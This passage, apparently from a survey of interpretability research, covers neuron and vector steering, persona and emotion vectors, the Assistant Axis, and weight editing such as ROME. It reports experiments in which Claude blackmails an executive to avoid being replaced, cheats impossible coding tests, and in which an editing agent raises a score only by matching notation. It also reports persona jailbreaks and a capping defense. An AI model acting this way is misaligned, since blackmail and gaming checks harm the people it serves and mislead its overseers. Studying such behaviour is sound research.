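Gemma's fragility seems to come from the kind of outsized coordinate described in the previous section. Nearly all the length of its stream lies along a single dimension. If one coordinate accounts for 95 percent of the stream's squared length, the other coordinates together are only √0.05, or about 0.22, times as long as the whole stream. A push of 0.31 times the stream's length is then about 1.4 times as long as those other coordinates combined, which is close to the point where the Qwen and Llama models collapse. Relative to the part of the stream that varies with the text, Gemma may be no more fragile than they are.

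Gemma also limits single neurons more directly, by normalizing the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. As a result, however high Liu set a neuron's activation, the alignment never rose above 0.19, and the text stayed coherent. Only adding a vector directly to the stream could raise it further. In models without this extra normalization, the two methods are equivalent.

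Even the weakest push in the persona census is stronger than what usually triggers a language switch, so the census can't distinguish a neuron that changes the reply at a strength of 0.3 from one that needs 1.25. Its strongest push is close to the strength at which Liu's Qwen models collapsed, which fits the large share of incoherent first attempts.

### How well the account predicts

Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, because coherent control means that the behavior changes before the text collapses. The rule is testable only if someone can estimate the trigger and the ceiling beforehand. Liu estimated ceilings from the weights, one run on generic text, and a constant for each family of models. Liu based the trigger estimates mainly on the type of behavior, because the account doesn't include a way to calculate triggers from the weights.

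Liu then predicted whether each of 15 new neurons, spread over five models, would have a control window, and tested the predictions by pushing the neurons. Eleven predictions were right, but ten of the neurons had a window, so predicting a window every time would have been right ten times. One extra correct answer in 15 is no real evidence that the account can identify which neurons have a window.

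Liu gives more weight to the predicted ceilings, which were off by 0.14 on average, or by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful, since a trigger of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.83 are 0.38 apart. But the average ceilings of the five Qwen and Llama models all lie between 0.81 and 0.86, so most of the accuracy probably comes from knowing the typical ceiling for each family rather than anything about the particular neuron.

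The rules for what would count against the account were also lenient, because a neuron that had no effect could never refute it. Liu predicted that two neurons near the end of the Qwen networks would work, but neither affected the behavior at any strength that left the text coherent. Under a rule set in advance, Liu treated them as neurons without a window, not as evidence against the law. This explanation is reasonable, since few layers remain after these neurons to act on the push.

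The advice to scale each push to the stream has better support. If two neurons write to a stream of length 200, and their write directions have lengths 1 and 5, multiplying both by 50 produces pushes of 0.25 and 1.25 times the stream's length. The weaker push may do nothing while the stronger one nearly destroys the text. One neuron in Llama had looked purely destructive at a fixed strength, but Liu found a usable range of strengths by varying the strength and pushing the neuron in the negative direction.

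### Why gradients can miss a controlling neuron

Pushing every neuron in a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually rank the neurons first and push only the most promising ones. A common ranking uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a neuron's activation changes by a tiny amount. This ranking can miss neurons that have a large effect only when pushed hard.

Suppose a model scores addition 2 points above multiplication. A push of size $g$ on neuron A reduces this gap by $g$, and the same push on neuron B reduces it by $20g^2$. At $g = 0.01$, A reduces the gap by 0.01 and B by only 0.002. With no push, B's gradient is zero, so a gradient ranking would put it last. But B flips the answer at $g = 0.32$, whereas A would need a push of 2, which is large enough to make the text collapse.

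Liu reports this pattern for the arithmetic neuron. It ranked last among 61 candidates by gradient but first by a measure of curvature, which corresponds to the $g^2$ term in the example. The neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. Gradient rankings also favor neurons with long write directions, which reach the point of collapse at lower activations.

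Liu tried using curvature to find controlling neurons, but the ones it picked out in a scan of 200 did nothing when pushed alone. It worked better to compare each neuron's average activation on two contrasting sets of prompts and then test the neurons that differed most. In a test on refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons ranked by gradient included none of four known controlling neurons, while the comparison method's top 19 after screening included all four. This test may favor the comparison method, since Liu generally used such comparisons to find controlling neurons in the first place.

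These results apply to a simple gradient computed at the next token. More elaborate gradient methods can find neurons that control an answer, as Arora and colleagues showed with two-step questions.

### Steering the steps of a chain of reasoning

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 such questions. For the Dallas question, their gradient method flagged 257 neurons as important. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" (two neurons), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

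They steered each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Steering the sixth group, for the concept of a state, left the top answer unchanged.

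The researchers hand-picked the neurons and chose a multiplier for each group using a single question, so luck may have played a part. Their test of one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions is stronger evidence. According to its description, neuron 8079 in layer 23 responds to "is" in text about state capitals. By multiplying its activation by numbers from 0 to 2, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

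These multipliers range from removing the neuron's contribution to doubling it, so the change never exceeds the neuron's existing contribution. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron is adding a vector of length 5. Doubling the activation adds another 5, while the pushes in the persona census would add between 50 and 125. Because such a small change is enough, the experiment is good evidence that Llama normally uses this neuron when it answers such questions. But a multiplier can't make an inactive neuron fire, so this method can't bring out a behavior unrelated to the prompt.

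### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

If a neuron's description predicts how steering with it will change a model's behavior, researchers can choose neurons without searching through thousands of replies. Shone and Dunlap tested this in open models. They or a Claude agent chose each neuron using the passages that activate it most, its automated description and the J-lens translation of its write direction. Adding the chosen neurons' write directions to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods, which need labeled examples or a learned dictionary of features.

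Even with so many neurons, a model probably wouldn't have one that closely matches a useful direction by chance. If the 442,368 write directions of Qwen3-8B pointed at random in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the one closest to a given steering vector would have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.08. That the chosen neurons can steer the model therefore suggests either that training has placed write directions much closer to useful ones than chance would, or that quite different directions can produce the same behavior.

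The neurons in this result were chosen for a purpose, so it doesn't mean that a typical neuron steers anything well. The prompts in a demonstration can be selected too. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* presents 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B that change which country the model names as the owner of various territories. The page displays prompts chosen to make each neuron's influence visible, so they show that the effect exists but not how often it would appear in ordinary geography questions.

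### Strong pushes and ordinary use

A strong push shows what a neuron can do to a model, which may differ from what the neuron normally does. In Liu's measurements, nearly all of the controlling neurons had an alignment close to zero before the push, and the behaviors changed only at 0.3 or above. To reach 0.3, one neuron must add a vector almost a third as long as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A neuron might come closer to this on the texts that activate it most, but few are likely to reach it.

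The effect can also change with steering strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task, but toward an unrelated task when added together. These vectors are special cases because they were trained to behave this way, but they show that a direction need not have a single meaning. A persona that appears at a strength of 1.25 therefore isn't a reliable label for the neuron at the strengths it reaches without steering.

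Pushing a neuron only as far as its strongest activations on real text would better show its ordinary role, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at those activations. For the neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese, a researcher could also check whether it is active when the model answers a Chinese user, then replace its activation with the value it has during English replies. If Qwen still wrote in Chinese, the neuron would not be necessary for writing in Chinese, even though it can switch the model to that language.

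## Steering traits along directions

To change a trait such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, researchers usually compute a direction from texts that differ in the trait. This direction normally involves many neurons, rather than following the write direction of just one.

### Finding a direction

The most common method subtracts two averages. Researchers run the model on $n_+$ texts that express the trait and $n_-$ texts that don't, record the residual stream $h$ at one layer, and compute

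$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-} h_i^{-}.$$

They then steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to the stream at that layer as it generates text, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns a vector $w$ for which the dot product $w \cdot h$ is high for texts with the trait and low for others. Researchers can add $w$ to the stream in the same way. An SAE already has a dictionary of directions, so they only have to pick a feature whose description fits the trait, then add its direction or fix the feature's value.

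These methods can give different directions for the same texts. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, and formal writing raises both of them while flattery raises only the first:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| casual, no flattery | (1, 1) |
| formal, no flattery | (3, 3) |
| casual, flattering | (3, 1) |
| formal, flattering | (5, 3) |

The best direction for detecting a trait can be a poor one for producing it. The flattering texts average (4, 2) and the others (2, 2), so $v$ is (2, 0). Adding $v$ to the casual text without flattery, (1, 1), gives (3, 1), which is the activation of the casual flattering text. But $v$ doesn't fully separate flattering texts from the others, because one of each has a first coordinate of 3. A probe with $w = (1, -1)$ separates them perfectly, giving 2 for both flattering texts and 0 for the others. But adding $w$ to the same casual text gives (2,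 0), whose second coordinate is lower than in any of the four texts.

### Personas and emotions

In 2025 Chen and coworkers introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and then subtracts averages as above. Researchers can use the vectors to monitor a trait, or subtract them to suppress one that further training accidentally introduced.

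*Steering at the Source* (2026) lists prompts for building such a vector. One prompt tells the model to show malice and focus on harming people, and its counterpart tells it to be ethical, helpful and focused on human wellbeing. Since the two prompts differ in more than malice, the resulting vector may capture helpfulness too.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to isolate single emotions more carefully. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

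They then tested the vectors in a fictional scenario. Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The strength of each push is a fraction of the residual stream's typical length:

| Push | Runs in which Claude blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| toward "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
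| toward "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

A strength of 0.05 is a tenth of the weakest steering strength in the persona census of Qwen3-8B, so the sheer size of the intervention is a less likely explanation here. The two vectors also have opposite effects, which counts against the idea that any disturbance makes Claude resort to blackmail.

The same vectors affected *reward hacking*, here meaning passing a programming test by a trick instead of solving the problem. On seven impossible coding tasks, the rate was about 5 percent when Claude was steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 percent when it was steered toward "desperate" at the same strength. In one transcript steered toward "desperate", Claude cheated without writing anything that looked emotional, so a reader could have missed the cause.

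Steering harder toward an emotion didn't always increase the behavior. Blackmail peaked at a steering strength of 0.025 toward "angry" and then declined, partly because at 0.1 Claude told the whole company about the affair instead, which was hardly better. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is doesn't explain the effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A push of 0.5 toward "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough for Claude to choose it 77 percent of the time over an activity it had previously rated equally. A push toward "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely matched how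 strongly the vector's activation had correlated with Claude's preferences without steering (a correlation of 0.85).

### The assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the character a chatbot normally plays. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. A model's Assistant Axis is its average activation during default replies minus its average over the roles it fully played.

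Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

This may explain some of the personas in the neuron census. The strongest pushes there shrink everything already in the stream by more than a third, including its component along the Assistant Axis. Some neurons may therefore produce personas by weakening the assistant character rather than by adding anything specific.

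Models can also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model had moved from the assistant end in one reply, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

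To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes the stream only when its component along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ now standing for the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the threshold is 5, capping adds 2 to a component of 3 and leaves a component of 6 unchanged. The threshold is set near the component's average value in normal assistant replies, so capping avoids the extreme activations that adding a large fixed amount can produce.

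In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on jailbreaks that assign the model a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks originally worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues chose the best layers and threshold using the same tests, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

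Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with an axis computed separately for each layer, so the "one direction" behind this result is actually 8 vectors in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

### Prompts on which steering backfires

An average effect can hide many failures. If steering raises the score of the desired answer by 3 on two of three questions and lowers it by 1 on the other, the average still rises by about 1.7.

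Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found many such reversals. They tested difference-of-averages vectors on 40 sets of questions with two answer options, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer for almost half of the questions. Some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option A rather than B, although the researchers had balanced these labels in the data. These vectors had probably captured something about the answer format as well as the trait.

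Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 sets of questions with the same Llama model. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions overall, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent between sets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that the effect of steering differs greatly between prompts and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

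These counts include every change in the wrong direction, however small, so they don't mean that steering flipped a third of the answers. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the exact share may differ in newer ones.

Braun and colleagues found that steering works best when adding the trait changes activations in a similar direction across texts. If it changes one text's activation by (1, 3) and another's by (1, −3), the average change is (1, 0), but each change has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average. Changes of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the same average, but both are closely aligned with it. Averaging produces a vector even when the trait has no single direction, so researchers need to check separately whether the individual changes align with the average.

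### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

People can also change a model's behavior by asking for what they want in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) for 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0.

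The detection column gives the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| fine-tuning with LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
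| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered badly, as in the flattery example. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction but steered much better than the other single-direction methods, so the others' low scores are partly due to how researchers find a direction and set its strength.

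Many of the concepts were narrow topics or particular kinds of words taken from SAE descriptions, so the ranking may not hold for broad traits. But with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction, and that result probably applies more widely.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad feature descriptions put SAEs at a disadvantage. They labeled features using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites' topics, the best-matching features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs because these topics were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled" damage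 and consider it more useful for research than for products.

A description that looks accurate may not identify the right feature. Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026 collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. In one group, all the features seemed related to blue, and the prompt asked for the color of a sapphire. The researchers picked these groups to show the problem, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

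### Side effects

Steering a model along one trait's direction usually changes other traits too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B while steering about 50 of them one at a time, weakly enough that the text stayed coherent. Steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

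Most of the side effects follow a single trade-off between long, detailed replies and short ones, which accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the results. Some behaviors on the list overlap in meaning, such as thoroughness and depth of explanation, so it isn't surprising that they change together. But overlap can't fully explain the result, because the main pattern in unsteered replies accounted for no more than 10 percent of their variation.

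The side effects between two traits can also run in opposite directions, depending on which trait is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. It explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering affects later layers, using only unsteered text. Their method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it flagged as important.

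Steering toward a sensible goal can still have harmful side effects. Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude less sycophantic by steering it away from "happy", "loving" or "calm", but this also made its replies harsher.

A steering vector may not control the trait it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on welfare. To build each vector, they gave the model moral dilemmas, once with an instruction to apply the theory and once with a neutral instruction, and compared its activations at the last token of the prompt. They then tested the vectors on other dilemmas in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

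Asking a model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point, with each score running from 0 to 1. The steering vectors changed both scores by nearly the same amount, and any advantage for the intended theory was reliably below 0.083 points. At the higher steering strength, 5 to 33 percent of the paired replies were identical word for word.

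Their explanation splits each vector into a shared part $s$ and a part $d$ that distinguishes the theories:

$$v_{\text{Kant}} = s + d, \qquad v_{\text{util}} = s - d.$$

For example, if the vectors are (4, 1) and (4, −1), then $s$ is (4, 0) and $d$ is (0, 1). The distinguishing part, $d$, makes up 1/17, or about 6 percent, of each vector's squared length. In the real models the figure was 5 to 8 percent, and the shared part, $s$, resembled the effect of asking for any ethical theory at all.

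A comparison with random vectors wouldn't have revealed this, because both theory vectors do change the replies. Xu and Sun therefore recommend comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a competing target. Some vectors pass this test. For example, the vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone each moved replies toward their own tone. Similarly, the "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects in Claude, which is evidence that they capture more than emotion in general.

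### Why a working direction doesn't imply a simple mechanism

Quite different vectors can also have the same effect. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding perpendicular components to a vector barely changed its effect on behavior in tests of five traits in two models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes ready-made persona vectors that rival vectors built specifically to control sycophancy.

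Two dissimilar vectors can have the same effect on a trait when later layers respond to only part of the added vector. Suppose a trait depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding (2, 1) then has the same effect on the trait as adding (2, −3), although their cosine similarity is only 0.12. Neither is the unique direction for the trait, and the second coordinate may affect something else that the experimenter didn't measure.

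A direction can also summarize a great many neurons. In most transformers, the residual stream is a sum of contributions, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The difference-of-averages vector is therefore

$$v = \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\right) w_j + \text{differences from attention and the original tokens},$$

where $w_j$ is the write direction of neuron $j$, and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are its average activations on the two sets of texts. Thousands of neurons may each differ slightly between the two sets, and the subtraction adds all those differences into one vector. A single push along it can then do the work of the whole collection, as in the first section's example with 2,000 neurons.

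Population codes in the brain have a similar structure. About 200 neurons in a monkey encode 50 dimensions of a face. Each dimension is a pattern across many cells, and a neuron with mixed selectivity can contribute to several patterns.

Finally, steering may produce a behavior through a process that the model doesn't normally use. For example, the "angry" vector in Claude directly makes swear words more likely. Once a swear word appears, the model may continue in the same tone, even if its harsh replies usually begin with a judgment that the user is wrong. The steered reply would be harsh either way, so a steering experiment couldn't show which process produced it.

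Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering, and found that "desperate" was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. Together with the drop in blackmail from 22 percent to zero when they steered away from "desperate", this makes it plausible that Claude normally uses something along that direction. But six versions is a small sample, and subtracting a fixed vector can push the activation below any value it would have without steering. A stricter test would take a run that ends in blackmail and replace only the stream's component along "desperate" with its value from a run that doesn't.

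## Editing facts and behaviors at chosen places in the weights

Steering changes a model only while someone keeps adding a vector to its activations, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent and goes into every copy of the model. Developers could use such edits to correct an outdated fact or remove a dangerous ability without retraining. The most direct approach is to find where the model stores the fact or ability and change only that place, though knowing the place may not help.

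### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

In 2022 Damai Dai and coworkers described *knowledge neurons* in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. For each fact, they used gradients to pick out a few neurons that seemed to contribute most to the right answer. Suppressing those neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and coworkers published the same year, goes further and replaces one fact with another. They chose which layer to edit by *causal tracing*, a form of patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model first reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and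 the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the original outputs of several neighboring MLP layers at one token. The share of the lost probability that comes back is the tracing effect:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For example, if restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54. Averaged over many facts, the effect was large in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". So Meng and coworkers edited layer 6 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

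### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one update

Suppose an editor wants GPT-J to place the Space Needle in Paris. Let $k$ be the list of activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' write directions. The MLP block then outputs $Wk$. ROME first searches for a different output, $v$, that would make the model continue with "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

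$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k},$$

where $C$ is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons is active together in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the block now produces the "Paris" output whenever it sees the Space Needle's pattern of activations.

In a layer with two neurons, an edit to one subject can also affect others. This example leaves out $C$ and assumes that the Space Needle activates the neurons at (3, 1). To move the output 10 units toward "Paris", the formula adds 3 units of "Paris" to the first neuron's write direction and 1 unit to the second's, which gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A landmark with activations (1, −3) gets 3 − 3 = 0, so the model still places it in its old location. A landmark with activations (2, 1) gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the model may place it in Paris too. Including the table $C$ reduces these unintended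 changes by making the edit depend less on patterns that are common in ordinary text.

"Rank-one" means that every column of the matrix changes by a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-J the matrix has about 67 million weights (4,096 × 16,384), so a ROME edit is confined to one layer but not to one neuron. In effect, the edit adds a steering vector that is active when the edited subject comes up.

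### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited with ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. Yet ROME scored 99 percent on average at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last.

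The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. The layer probably explained so much simply because editing failed at the last layer and worked almost perfectly at the others. That near-perfect success also left little variation for tracing to predict. Still, tracing accounted for only about a fiftieth of the 5.3 percent that the layer left unexplained.

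Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and tasks with more room for failure, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing results added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most clearly when the edit had to recover the right answer from a noised subject, which is the same task that tracing performs.

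They suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose ten layers each add 1 point to the score for "Seattle". Tracing is meant to find those ten layers, but an edit can work at any layer where a change can add 12 points to "Paris", even if that layer is not one of the ten. Tracing may still help with other choices, such as which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing effects are large, than at other tokens.

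*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and coworkers, 2024) gave the strongest reply. It compared edits confined to the MLP layers that look up a fact with edits confined to components chosen by other localization methods. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the format of the question changed and were harder to undo with further training. Location may therefore affect how thoroughly an edit works even when it has little effect on whether the new answer appears.

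### When random places work as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked what a successful edit reveals about where a behavior is located in a model. An earlier method had made the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding vectors at 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, those whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this difference as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

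The comparison depended on how good the added vectors were. Wang and Veitch next used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads then worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often did too. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If those 24 are typical, more than 200 of the model's heads could each be mistaken for the place where the model stores truthfulness.

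This is partly because a trained edit has a lot of freedom. The single-head edits write their vector through one head, but they set its strength at each token from the output of all 32 heads in the layer, so they can use information that the edited head doesn't have. As the section on single neurons described, random directions could also steer a model once the strength of the push varied with the context. The more freedom an edit has, the less we can infer from its success about the place it was applied.

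### Implied facts and repeated edits

A rank-one edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has no step that works out the consequences, such as that the tower is now in France and is no longer one of Seattle's sights. The edit responds to the activations for "Space Needle", so a prompt such as "A famous tower in Seattle is the" never triggers it, and the model can still answer with the Space Needle. Even when a question names the Space Needle, the edit may not help the model find the country, because its output was chosen to make the model write "Paris", not to supply "Paris" to a later step. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zexuan Zhong and coworkers found that edited models often recalled a new fact correctly but failed badly on multi-step questions that depended on it.

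Repeated edits cause a different problem, because each one slightly changes the output for unrelated subjects. Suppose an edit adds a vector of length 10 for its own subject and 2 percent of that vector, a disturbance of length 0.2, for a typical unrelated subject. After 1,000 edits in random directions, the disturbances add up to about 0.2 × √1,000, or 6.3, more than half the size of a deliberate edit. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and coworkers found that models repeatedly edited with ROME or MEMIT at first lost earlier edits and general ability slowly, then collapsed abruptly.

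AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, restricts each update so that it has almost no effect on a large sample of activations that the editor wants to protect. In the two-neuron example, protecting the landmark at (2, 1) means the update must be a multiple of (1, −2), because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Moving the Space Needle by 10 units now takes additions of 10 and −20, an update about seven times as large as before. The landmark at (1, −3), which the first edit did not move, now moves by 70. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it has much more room to avoid such side effects, but the protection still covers only patterns like those in the sample.

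Published success rates were also too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and coworkers traced much of the problem to tests that gave the model the correct earlier words of an answer as it produced each new one. When models had to write their own answers to realistic questions, success fell from a reported 96.8 percent to 38.5 percent. Current methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row.

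By 2026, researchers were also letting AI agents choose the edits. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model studied the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to learn why that model got stuck in loops while reasoning. The agent changed the write directions of 64 neurons in each of two layers, about 0.016 percent of the weights, and accuracy on a math test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Nobody compared this with random edits of the same size, so it's unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

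Koltcov and colleagues added such controls in their own experiments on a small math model. In one task, an agent had to make the model's solutions to differential equations match reference answers. The agent raised the matching score by changing at most 0.0084 percent of the weights, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same. The score rose only because the model now wrote its formulas in the references' notation.

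A second task, sorting comments into seven emotions, showed a real improvement. On unseen comments, the model's score (an average of accuracy measures over the seven classes, from 0 to 1) rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. A standard statistical classifier, written into weights that the agent had selected, reached 0.424. So once the place and form of an edit were chosen, an ordinary procedure could calculate the new values about as well as the agent. Koltcov and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary search could have found an equally good place.

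### Replacing a fact is easier than deleting it

A single ROME edit can replace a fact, but making a model fail to recall one usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap trace recall to several paths through the network, and if one is cut, the others can still supply the answer. Replacing the answer doesn't require finding any of these paths, because an added vector for a different answer only has to outweigh their combined contribution.

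This also limits what we can infer from a successful ROME edit about where a fact is stored. The neurons in other layers that supplied "Seattle" before the edit may still supply it, but the model writes "Paris" because "Paris" now has the higher score.

### Training only the most important weights

Super weights, the single weights whose deletion can wreck a model, might seem to be ideal places to edit. If one number matters so much, a small adjustment to it should accomplish a lot. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-1B on four-option science questions while letting only selected weights change:

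| What they trained | Weights trained | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
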